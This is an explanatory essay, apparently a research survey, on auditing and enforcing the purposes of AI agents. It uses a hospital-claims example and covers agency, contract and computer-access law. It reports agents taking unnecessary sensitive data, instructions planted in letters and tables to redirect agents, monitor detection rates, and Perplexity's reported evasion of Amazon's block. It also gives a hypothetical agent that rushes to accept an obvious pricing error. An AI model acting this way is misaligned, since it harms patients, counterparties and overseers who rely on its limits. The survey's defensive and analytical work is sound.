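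All four could apply to the hospital's agent. If it wrongly believed that the record would raise the chance of settlement to 0.9, it opened the record as part of a plan for payment, so the access was for payment by the theory's definition. The access would still fail an audit that used the true figure of 0.6. Failing would not show that the *hospital* had another purpose either, because the audit tests the agent's plan.

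AI agents often open data they do not need, even when nobody has tampered with the agents. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 invented tasks in fields such as healthcare and finance, with no attacker or planted instructions. The researchers decided in advance which data each task required, counting an item only if the task could not be completed correctly without it. Every task could be completed using only the required data, but the agents took other sensitive data in 7% to 52% of tasks, depending on the model. Models that completed more tasks generally took more unnecessary data. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to avoid taking unnecessary data reduced its rate only from 48% to 36%.

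The researchers built each task around a temptation, such as an unrelated file next to the right one, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary work. The models are also no longer the latest. But the results suggest that unnecessary access is weak evidence of a hidden purpose. For example, if 1% of an agent's runs have a hidden purpose that always leads to unnecessary access, and 20% of the other runs include such access by mistake, then only about 5% of the runs with unnecessary access have a hidden purpose.

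An auditor could tolerate small mistakes, but it is hard to decide how small. In the example above, opening a useless record reduced the plan's value by only 0.03, from 0.6 to 0.57. With a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor would excuse the kind of access the hospital wants to catch. The auditor could instead measure how well the agent plans on tasks where the best plan is known. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with mazes, comparing an agent's moves with an optimal route. The hospital could use practice claims, although an agent that plans well on those might not plan well on a real claim.

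The algorithm's first check also fails an agent that takes two different actions in the same state, even if both are equally good. Agents built on language models could fail for this reason alone, because the models often choose partly at random. A fair audit of such an agent would have to drop the requirement that it always take the same action in the same state.

### Opening information and using it

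An agent may have to open a record that includes information it is not allowed to use. The 2013 paper illustrates this with an advertising network that looks up a website visitor in a database, which also reveals the visitor's gender. The network has promised not to use gender for marketing. One advertisement is worth 9 for a woman and 3 for a man, a second is worth 3 for a woman and 9 for a man, and a third is worth 7 for anyone.

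Tschantz and colleagues work out what the network would do if it could not tell men from women. If visitors are equally likely to be men or women, each of the first two advertisements is worth 6 on average, so the network should show everyone the third. Showing women the first and men the second would reveal that it was using gender.

An auditor could test the hospital's agent in a similar way by replacing the psychiatric notes with pages about a sprained wrist. But an agent that attaches the whole record to every claim could pass this test if the auditor counted "send the record" as a single action, even though the agent would still have disclosed the notes.

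### More than one purpose

An action can also serve two purposes at once. Suppose the hospital asks its agent both to settle the claim and to check the quality of the patient's care, which HIPAA also permits. Opening an old record carries a penalty of 0.05 and a benefit of 0.03 for each purpose. Ignoring delay, the benefit outweighs the penalty only when both purposes are counted. An audit for either purpose alone would therefore report a violation, even though both purposes are allowed.

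The auditor could combine the two rewards, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each, and would find it harder to say which purpose an action was for. Tschantz and colleagues describe a man in Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would drive if he were going to only one of the cities, but he has to fly to have time for both. If the auditor tests for purpose by asking what he would have done without one of the engagements, both flights would count as being for both purposes, and the conference should perhaps pay for his flight to New York. Tschantz and colleagues find this counterintuitive and leave the problem unsolved.

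Purposes are easier to separate when they influence different decisions. Yahoo had promised not to contact children for marketing. Suppose it renames its games website to make it easier to market, then tells its users, including children, the new address. Tschantz and colleagues argue that Yahoo kept its promise, because once it had decided on the new name, it contacted users to provide good customer service. Likewise, even if the hospital chose an AI agent to save money, the agent would still be acting for payment when it opened a record to settle a claim.

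### Running the agent again

If the hospital has saved enough of its agent's original run, it can roughly recreate the situation and test what the agent does with a clearer X-ray, which an auditor cannot do with the doctor.

A rerun can show whether an action helped. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restores a simulated back office to its exact state before a chosen step, replaces one action and lets the same agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times, because an agent may do better just by getting another try. The difference between the two success rates estimates the effect of the new action. The hospital could use this method to replace its guesses of 0.6 and 0.9 with measurements. It would need a realistic simulation of the insurer and many more than five runs, because with only five, one settlement would change the measured rate by 20 percentage points.

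This would show whether opening the record was useful, but not why the agent opened it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who says an agent acted because of something in its history should test the claim by rerunning the agent from the same state, changing only the relevant part of what it sees. For example, the hospital could add a note in which the insurer says it will consider only the surgeon's notes. If the agent still opened the whole record, that would count against the explanation that it was trying to win, as it would for claims that the psychiatric pages cannot help settle.

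Restoring exactly the same state is difficult because a saved file can omit something that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task and restored each one several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

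That experiment used a fixed set of actions and no language model. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. The hospital would then have to run the agent many times with and without the insurer's note and compare how often it opens the record.

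## Checking an AI agent's actions against a purpose as it works

An audit might show that the hospital's agent should not have opened the whole record, but by then the coding company already has the pages about depression. Several recent systems check each step before the agent takes it. The details vary, but the usual design has five steps:

1. Software takes the user's request before the agent reads any e-mails, documents or web pages, since these could contain planted instructions.
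2. It turns the request into a short-lived statement of what the agent may do.
3. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, the software compares the call with the statement.
4. It allows the call, refuses it or asks a person.
5. It logs the request, the statement, the call and the decision.

Suppose the clerk writes, "Sort out the refused knee claim. The insurer says we used the wrong code." The software might turn this into permission to read the claim, read the surgeon's notes from the operation, send those notes to the coding company if the clerk agrees, and resubmit the claim, all within an hour.

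| What the agent proposes | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read the claim | Allow |
| Open the full twenty-year record | Refuse |
| Read the surgeon's notes on the knee | Allow |
| Send those notes to the coding company | Ask the clerk |
| Send the insurer the patient's complete history | Refuse |

The last proposal comes from a line hidden in the insurer's letter. The agent may follow that line, but the line cannot add anything to the statement, which the software wrote before the agent opened the letter. The software doesn't have to recognise the line as an attack or work out why the agent proposed the call.

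However, the clerk never mentioned the surgeon's notes, so the whole check depends on correctly inferring that the claim called for those notes and no others.

### Turning a request into a certificate

Zhu and Wang (2026) built a system of this kind, described in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*. The statement, which they call an intent certificate, lists the types of action the user asked for (such as reading or deleting), the records involved, and limits on the effects, such as a maximum amount. It also includes an expiry time and a confidence score for the software's interpretation of the request.

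The system uses the certificate twice. It first hides tools that the request does not need, so an agent summarising this month's records never sees the tool for exporting them in bulk. It then checks the contents of each call, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool. If the user asked for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent proposes 2350, the call fails the check even though creating an entry was allowed. The system can deny a call, ask the user to clarify, save a draft for review, calculate its effects first, ask for confirmation, or execute the call.

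A certificate can only reduce the permissions the agent already has, even if the model that helps write certificates makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction. But a faulty certificate may still allow much more than the user asked for.

Zhu and Wang tested the system with three openly available models on 34 invented tasks, running each task three times per model. Of the 306 runs, 108 involved legitimate tasks and 198 involved attacks or ambiguous requests.

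| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Completed an unsafe action | 0 of 198 |
| Saved an unsafe action as a draft | 40 of 198 |
| Completed a legitimate task without review | 0 of 108 |
| Saved a legitimate task as a draft | 36 of 108 |

The second zero makes the first much less impressive, because a system that completes nothing can't do much harm. Most of the failures on legitimate tasks were ordinary errors, with malformed tool calls in 67 of the 108 runs.

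Zhu and Wang did not run the same models without certificates, so the results do not show how much the certificates helped. In a separate test with 176 scripted cases, the underlying permission system allowed no unsafe actions to be completed, even without certificates. But in every attack or ambiguous case without them, the system either left an unnecessary high-risk tool visible or accepted an action that didn't fit the request. Certificates that the researchers wrote themselves prevented both problems in all of these cases.

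Certificates written by models were less precise. The three models identified the right type of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the right records in only 18% to 58%. In the hospital case, a model would probably recognise that the clerk wanted something read and sent, but it would be less reliable at specifying which pages, the point in dispute.

### Checking against the deployer's purpose

Because these certificates start from the user's request, they would not stop a clerk from asking for a neighbour's record if the agent's ordinary permissions covered it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Microsoft that instead checks the user's request against a standard taken from the organisation that deployed the agent.

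The standard is an "intent profile", which a model writes once for each agent. It covers the agent's purpose, tasks, tools, data and forbidden behaviour. The model draws on three sources, in order of priority:

1. organisational intent, meaning the organisation's policies
2. role intent, meaning the duties and limits of the job the agent does
3. developer intent, meaning the agent's instructions, tools and settings

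A lower source can fill gaps in a higher one but cannot permit what the higher one forbids. If the hospital's privacy policy limits disclosures to what a dispute requires, the line "always attach full documentation" in the agent's instructions would not override it.

A checking model then uses the profile to classify each interaction as benign, out of scope, abusive or malicious. An innocent request to plan a holiday would be out of scope for the claims agent. A deliberate attempt to use the agent for another purpose is abusive, and an attack, such as trying to steal data, is malicious.

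To test this, Copty and colleagues created 887 interactions with 35 invented agents. They fixed the correct class of each interaction before a model wrote the text. In a manual review of 100 interactions, 98% were correctly labelled. They scored the checking model by F1, which is high only if the model finds most members of a class and is usually right when it assigns that class.

| What the checking model saw | Average F1 | F1 for out-of-scope requests |
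|---|---|---|
| The interaction only | 43% | 2% |
| The interaction and the three sources as raw text | 45% | 8% |
| The interaction and the intent profile | 79% | 76% |

All the information in the profile was already in the three sources, so most of the improvement seems to have come from organising it. The improvement may also be partly specific to this test, since the same team designed the profile and the classes.

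A second test used AgentDojo, an existing collection of simulated tasks in which software can check whether a planted instruction succeeded. Copty and colleagues gave monitors the records of more than 10,000 completed runs. The monitor with a profile rated a run with a successful attack as more suspicious than a run without one 94.9% of the time. The figure was 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, which checks an agent's actions against the user's request. But at the researchers' fixed threshold for raising an alert, 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's alerts were correct, compared with 75.9% for the monitor with a profile.

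Those figures imply that the profile monitor wrongly flagged about 9% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. If a hospital had a thousand disputed claims a year and ten went wrong in this way, the monitor would catch about nine and raise about ninety false alarms. The hospital might see fewer false alarms than that, because nearly all of the test runs without a successful attack contained a failed attack.

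The two approaches catch different problems. A profile for the claims agent would probably permit work on any disputed claim, so it might not catch the error if the agent opened the wrong patient's claim. A certificate for this request should catch it. A hospital could require every action to pass both checks.

### Limiting what the agent keeps

Neither check controls information that an agent remembers and reuses later, and purpose labels in databases don't either. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent may need to read more information than it should keep. To answer "Do I have a meeting reminder?", for example, the agent may have to read a notification that includes a name, an address and a phone number, but it only needs to keep the yes or no answer.

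"IR" stands for intermediate representation, a form between the user's words and the steps a computer carries out. A small language model reads only the user's task and proposes what information the task requires. Ordinary software turns this proposal into a fixed program that defines what to look for, how to combine it, and which results it may return. When the agent saves a memory, writes a summary or hands work to another agent, the system rebuilds that text from the approved results only.

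For the knee claim, the program might check whether the surgeon's notes support the billing code and keep only the answer. Chen and colleagues prove that if two records give the same answers to all of the program's queries, the agent keeps the same facts from both. Replacing the psychiatric notes with pages about a sprained wrist would therefore leave the agent's memory of this task unchanged. But the proof takes the program as given, so if the software interpreted the clerk's request as "summarise the patient's record", the summary could legitimately include the depression.

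The main test had 1,200 cases, divided equally among three common frameworks for building agents. Purpose IR kept out all unauthorised information in 99.6% of cases, completed the task in 83.3%, and did both in the same share. Fides, a system that tracks where sensitive information flows, did both in 55.8% of cases, and agents with no protection did so in 23.9%. Without the step that rebuilds text from approved results, Purpose IR kept out all unauthorised information in 34.9% of cases.

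On tasks that combined several pieces of information, the small model led to the right program in 194 of 300 cases, compared with 288 for a much larger model. These mistakes made the system less useful, but no information leaked in any of the 300 cases with either model.

The hospital's agent also sends files to outsiders, and PrivacyLens, an existing set of 493 cases about actions such as sending messages, is a closer match for that task. Purpose IR's actions were both private and helpful in 77.3% of these cases, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method, but they still revealed information they should not have in about 13%. Fides's actions did so in about 4% of cases but were helpful in only 37.3%. A hospital might reasonably prefer Fides for psychiatric notes.

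### Signed mandates in agent payments

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent usually can't see what the user asked for. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, gives the shop a signed record of what the user authorised. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, is continuing work on the standard.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls these records mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present, they see and approve the final basket. Otherwise they approve limits in advance, such as a budget, and the agent later signs a specific purchase with its own digital key. The shop and the payment companies use ordinary software, not a language model, to check that the purchase is within the limits. The approval screen must not rely on a language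 model either. To prevent an agent from using one approval twice, the protocol forbids it to present a second purchase under the same limits unless it has received a rejection of the first.

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since. The mandate also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's basket, which ties the approval to those items at that price. In a dispute, this is strong evidence of what the user authorised, much better than an agent's account of the conversation.

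The mandate is weaker evidence of what the user wanted, because the agent drafts it after working out what the user would like it to do, and AP2 does not cover how the agent works that out. Suppose a user asks for a train to Leeds for a meeting on Friday, and signs a mandate specifying the destination, the date and a maximum price. If the agent buys a ticket for a train that arrives after the meeting, the purchase passes every check but is useless to the user.

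A signature also cannot show that the user read the text carefully, or that nobody else was using their phone. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which analyzed an earlier version of the protocol, identified forged mandates and coerced agents as further risks. The record of the user's limits was called an "intent mandate" in that version and is now called an "open mandate," which is a more accurate name for a list of limits.

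The hospital could apply the idea by having the clerk sign an approval to send the surgeon's notes to the coding company. Unlike a log entry that reads "intent: resolve disputed claim", the approval would show whose wishes it recorded, but it still would not show why the agent attached any particular page.

### Declared purpose and inferred intent

A certificate, a profile and a mandate all set out a purpose before the agent acts. A declared purpose can be wrong or too broad, but it stays the same until someone changes it, so an auditor can compare it with the log months later. Inferred intent is a guess based on the agent's behaviour, and each new action can change it. It can reflect things nobody thought to write down, but an auditor may struggle to reconstruct why the software made a particular guess, especially if the underlying model has since changed.

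Technology companies disagree about how much weight to give such guesses. Their publications help explain their positions but are not independent evidence that the products work.

Databricks checks an agent's actions against a declared purpose. In *Permission isn't purpose*, Sinha and Zaharia describe an agent that checks the quality of a customer table and posts a summary. Someone has planted a fake notice in the table with an instruction to give an outside auditor access. The agent has permission to grant access because it needs to do so for other jobs. For this session, however, a person has approved a purpose that allows reading the table, requires consent for posting the summary, and rules out granting access. The system therefore blocks the grant.

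Google also wants to use inferred intent. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes a minimum set of fixed rules with an AI "reasoning engine" on top. The engine bases its decisions on who is asking, what they are working on, what they have done recently, and what the user and the agent appear to intend. It can allow an action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as requiring a manager's approval. In one example, someone logs in as an experienced administrator but looks up basic facts about the company's systems, then starts a rapid series of risky operations. The engine stops the operations and requires the person to touch a physical security key. This pattern would be hard to capture in a fixed rule.

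Cloudflare holds that inferred intent may inform risk judgements but should not be used to enforce access. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, argues that an attacker can influence the inference through the same text that influences the agent. Silverlock would limit the agent's powers so that there is less to judge. A person defines a template for each type of task, such as one that lets an accounting agent read three tables and post to one channel. The agent cannot gain more powers during the task. Once it reads protected data, the system can automatically remove other powers, such as contacting outside addresses, whatever the agent is trying to do.

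In *Google Beyond Zero makes intent the security boundary*, Vigfusson agrees with Google that systems should check individual actions, but asks whether they should infer intent or prove it cryptographically. Cryptographic proof would face the same limits as a signed mandate.

The hospital example is a strong case for fixed technical permissions. If an agent working on a coding dispute cannot open psychiatric notes, nobody has to guess correctly what it is trying to do. But the permissions need careful design. A rule that cut off outside contact once the agent read any medical notes would also stop it from sending the surgeon's notes. Silverlock acknowledges that broad restrictions will block harmless work.

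The two sides partly agree. Google keeps a minimum set of fixed rules, and Silverlock says that the two approaches fit together. They differ most over whether a guess about intent should be able to loosen access controls as well as tighten them. Valente and Zalewski want permissions to expand and contract with what someone needs at the time, and they envisage dropping some challenges when the risk seems low. A wrong guess that relaxes a control can expose a patient's records, whereas one that only removes permissions or prompts a question usually just causes a delay. This favours using inferred intent only to restrict access, at least for sensitive data, although a delay can also be dangerous if the agent is fetching a patient's allergies for an emergency team.

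Some of these checks are already in commercial use. *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, from UMass Amherst, reports that Google's platform for business agents now compares proposed tool calls with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* describes the industry as in the early stages of adopting continuous checking.

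### Vague requests and changing purposes

If the clerk writes "Send them whatever they need", checking cannot recover a limit the clerk never set. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, suggest separating what is missing into four questions: what the user is asking for, what evidence the agent may rely on, what methods it may use, and who has the authority to approve the result. The answers define a "delegation envelope". The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and refers the matter to someone else or does nothing outside it.

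Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent can reserve a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200, but it has to refer an international trip to someone else. They have not tested this proposal. A hospital's version might let the agent send the surgeon's notes from the disputed operation and require it to ask before sending anything else in the record.

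Checking calls one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. Armesto and Kolb point out that a company may let the same person draft and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. In *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, Banerjee (2026) describes a retailer whose agent could read transaction records and write to a draft ledger. The agent combined the two permissions in a way that nobody would have approved, and the result drew regulators' attention. To catch such combinations, a system has to check the sequence of actions as well as the latest one.

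Purposes can also change partway through a task. If the insurer accepts the billing code but then questions whether the patient was fit for surgery, the psychiatric notes may become relevant, but the original statement still forbids them. If the software updated the statement from the insurer's letter, an outsider could change the agent's permissions. Zhu and Wang would issue a new certificate for each stage, with the user confirming risky ones. Sinha and Zaharia require a person to approve a change, and Silverlock requires a newly authorised task. Under each approach, the clerk would probably have to confirm that the dispute had changed.

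Such confirmations only help if people read them. Silverlock warns that people who are asked for approval at every step get tired and click by reflex, and proposes asking only for exceptional decisions. The 40 unsafe drafts in Zhu and Wang's test did no immediate harm, but a tired reviewer could also have approved those.

### Errors by the checker

A stricter check usually refuses more legitimate work. When Zhu and Wang rescored their recorded runs under tighter rules, unsafe drafts fell from 40 to 0, but legitimate drafts fell from 36 to 15. Copty and colleagues found a milder trade-off when they used profiles to rewrite or block requests before they reached a simulated agent. Average success across the four classes rose from 69% to 85%, while success on benign requests fell from 97% to 91%. The agent still fully refused only 66% of malicious requests. InfoQ (2026) lists false positives,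 auditing and cost among the difficulties smaller security teams face with Google's approach.

If the checker is a language model, it can misread a request just as the agent can. In Zhu and Wang's tests, the model that best identified the right records also recommended immediate execution for 86% of high-risk requests. Their system overrides such recommendations with fixed rules. This risk is a good reason to have a model suggest limits and ordinary software enforce them, where the limits are precise enough for software to check.

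Letting the agent state its own purpose creates another weakness. Banerjee proposes that an agent declare its task, receive a short-lived credential for it, and lose access if its behaviour starts to diverge from that task. Cryptography can establish which agent made the declaration, but not whether the declaration is true or whether a planted instruction could have shaped it. Sinha and Zaharia let an agent draft its purpose, but a person must approve it and the agent cannot widen it afterwards. Silverlock similarly wants the software that enforces the rules to produce the logs, and the agent's own account only to supplement them.

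### Whose purpose the checks use

Most of these systems use "intent" to mean what the agent is asked, required or allowed to do, rather than the agent's own aim. Zhu and Wang define it as the enforceable content of a request and explicitly exclude the user's unobservable mental state. Copty and colleagues use "agent intent" to mean what the organisation, the role and the developer require of the agent. An AP2 mandate records the limits a user approved. Auth0 likewise considers the user's intention for the agent more important than the agent's own.

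These checks compare an action with the purpose of a user or deployer, so they would work just as well on a program with no intentions. Someone who agrees with Searle that computers have no aims of their own could use them without contradiction. Google's reasoning engine is a partial exception because it also tries to infer the agent's intent from its prompts, plans and tool calls. But it does so to check whether the agent's access matches what the user wanted and what the company allows.

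A refusal therefore doesn't show why the agent tried the action. If the software stops the hospital's agent from opening the twenty-year record, the agent may have been trying to win the claim, or it may routinely open whole records. The log of what it tries next would be better evidence of its aim.

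## Whose act it is under agency, contract and computer-access law

Suppose the hospital's software lets the file through, and the coding company replies that it can check the code the same day for $400. The agent accepts, though nobody at the hospital has seen the offer. Whether the hospital owes the $400, and whether it sent the file, depends on when the law attributes one entity's act or state of mind to another. Agency law has answers for cases where one person acts for another.

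### How one person's act binds another

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often follow, has four relevant rules. They are easiest to understand in a case where a human clerk handles the claim.

Actual authority covers what the clerk reasonably believes the hospital wants, based on what the hospital has told him or done. It also covers steps necessary or incidental to the hospital's objectives. If the hospital has told the clerk to get the claim settled quickly, his authority may well include paying for a same-day check.

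Apparent authority protects outsiders. If the hospital has privately forbidden the clerk to buy anything, but has paid the coding company's last ten invoices for checks he ordered, the company can reasonably believe that he is allowed to order another. The hospital has to pay because its own conduct created that belief.

An employer is also liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even against instructions. A clerk who sends too many pages because he wants to win the claim is doing his job badly, so the hospital is liable if the disclosure was wrongful. The hospital is generally not liable if he sends the pages to a newspaper out of spite, because the Restatement excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

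Finally, if the clerk learns something that matters to his duties, such as a warning that the coding company has lost patients' data, the law generally imputes that knowledge to the hospital, even if he tells nobody.

Three of these rules depend on the clerk's own beliefs, purpose or knowledge. Apparent authority is the easiest to apply when the clerk is a program, because it depends on what the outsider believed.

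### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In the Restatement, an agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and who owes the principal loyalty. "Person" includes companies and other entities that can hold rights and owe duties, but an AI agent can do neither. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In law, then, the hospital's AI agent is closer to a tool than to an employee.

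Treating the agent as a tool, like a fax machine, both hurts and helps the hospital. The hospital cannot argue that the agent was acting for its own purposes when it sent the psychiatric pages, because a tool has no purposes. But a tool also has no knowledge, so if the agent read the warning about lost data and no human did, there is no knowledge to impute to the hospital. A hospital that replaced its clerks with agents could be responsible for more acts while having less knowledge attributed to it.

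Some scholars would borrow from agency law. Kolt uses it mainly to diagnose problems that arise because agents often know things their principals don't, have discretion, and may not be loyal. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that humans are responsible for what AI agents do, and oppose giving the agents legal personhood, however much they come to resemble human agents.

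A court could also borrow the rules without treating software as a person, by asking whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have been acting within the job. This works reasonably well for acts. A clerk who is tricked by a forged letter into sending a patient's full history still means to serve the hospital, so the hospital would be liable for what he did. By analogy, it would also be liable for an agent that followed a planted instruction. The approach works less well when an agent routinely sends whole files without any purpose, because the rule was written for employees who act with a purpose.

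### Contracts that software makes

For the $400, American law has a more direct answer. Every state except New York has adopted some form of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate or respond to transactions without a human reviewing each one. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. So the hospital probably owes the money, and no court has to decide whether its agent meant to accept.

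Section 10 of the act lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's machine avoid the result, under certain conditions, if the machine gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The section gives no such right to a business whose own machine makes an error. That business has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, under which the outcome often depends on what the other side knew.

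*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, shows how awkward this becomes when both sides are programs. B2C2 used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault stopped Quoine's program from posting orders. The exchange then automatically closed out some customers' positions, buying ether at whatever price was on offer. Ether was trading at about 0.04 bitcoin, but B2C2's program lacked market data and used its fallback price of about 10 bitcoin. It sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

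Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. Since a program knows nothing in the relevant sense, the majority looked to the programmer. They asked what he had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, including whether he had expected that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept such a price. He had set the price to protect B2C2, without anything like these events in mind, so the contracts stood. The majority also thought that the buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

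The reasoning depended on the program being deterministic. Because it always gave the same output for the same input, it was fair to treat it as carrying out its author's decisions. A language model has no author whose decisions it carries out in this way. Suppose the coding company's software offers the same-day check for $4 by mistake, and the hospital's agent writes in its reasoning record, "This price is obviously an error. Accept before they correct it." Nobody who trained or configured the agent ever thought about the price of coding checks. Under the majority's test, nobody on the hospital's side knew of the mistake, so the hospital could keep a bargain that would be in serious doubt if a clerk had written the same words.

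Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test suits language models better because a court can apply it without establishing the state of mind of a programmer or the agent.

### What a chatbot tells customers

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide whether an airline was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to another page on the site, which stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

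Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it owed Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

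The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but it rejects the idea that a company can treat its own software as a third party. Liability did not depend on whether the chatbot was trying to mislead Moffatt, and an out-of-date web page with the same wording would presumably have led to the same result.

### Permitted access for a bad purpose

These rules cover what an organisation's agent does in its name, while computer-access law applies when an agent enters somebody else's computer. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. It is a criminal law, but victims whose losses are large enough can also sue under it.

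In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not enforce purpose limits on information a person is allowed to access. A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database, but his department's policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The law firm Ropes & Gray summarises the rule as follows: people exceed their authorisation when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not when they take permitted information for an improper purpose.

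The Court described this as a question of whether gates are up or down. A person either may enter an area of the system or may not, and their reason for entering makes no difference. The majority feared that any other reading would make much everyday computer use, such as sending personal e-mail from a work machine, a federal crime.

If a hospital's records system lets claims staff open any patient's file, a clerk who looks up a neighbour out of curiosity has broken HIPAA's rules and probably his contract, but not the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The same is true if he has an AI agent look up the file.

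Purpose can still matter indirectly, because a hospital can turn a purpose limit into a gate. If its database refuses to release psychiatric notes for a coding dispute, those notes are off limits for that job in a fairly literal sense. The law is less clear when someone gets them by entering a false purpose. That could count as bypassing a closed gate, or as using one that opens for anyone who enters an accepted purpose. *Van Buren* does not settle the question, because the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

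### How Perplexity's assistant shopped on Amazon

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a federal appeals court applied the statute to an AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, which has an optional agent called the Assistant. A user can ask the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it. WSGR, another law firm, sets out how the court understood the process, which runs roughly as follows:

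1. The browser, on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction for the next step.
4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, which contacts Amazon again if necessary.

Perplexity's servers therefore decide what to do next, but only the user's browser exchanges messages with Amazon.

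Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Assistant instead worked inside customers' password-protected accounts, and Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string, a short piece of text that would have identified the Assistant to Amazon as an AI agent. Amazon had announced before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's agents into its store. According to Amazon's account, reported in IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon then blocked Comet, Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, and Amazon sent a letter demanding that Perplexity stop.

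Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that using "code rather than a lockpick" did not make Perplexity's trespass any less unlawful.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. The order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company that used Facebook members' logins, with their consent, to reach their accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Amazon had revoked Perplexity's access, so customers could not restore it. The appeals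 court soon put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

### Whose intention the parties argued about

The statute requires intentional access, so the parties also disputed whose intention counted. Perplexity argued that any intention to enter a protected page, such as the checkout, belonged to the user, who had asked for the purchase. In its reply brief, summarised in MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), it added that a company does not intentionally enter Amazon's servers just by building a browser or responding automatically to its users' prompts. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers played an active part by directing where the Assistant went.

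Both descriptions are accurate. The user supplied the goal and Perplexity's system chose the steps, which is how Chai and Railton describe most current agents. At the June hearing, Stockopedia reported, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could picture the user handing Perplexity a key, and said that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

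### The ruling of August 2026

The Ninth Circuit did not need to answer that question. In an opinion by Judge Milan Smith on 4 August, it cancelled the order against Perplexity because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

The court started from *Van Buren*, which treats access as entering a computer system or a part of one. It then considered which of three candidates had entered.

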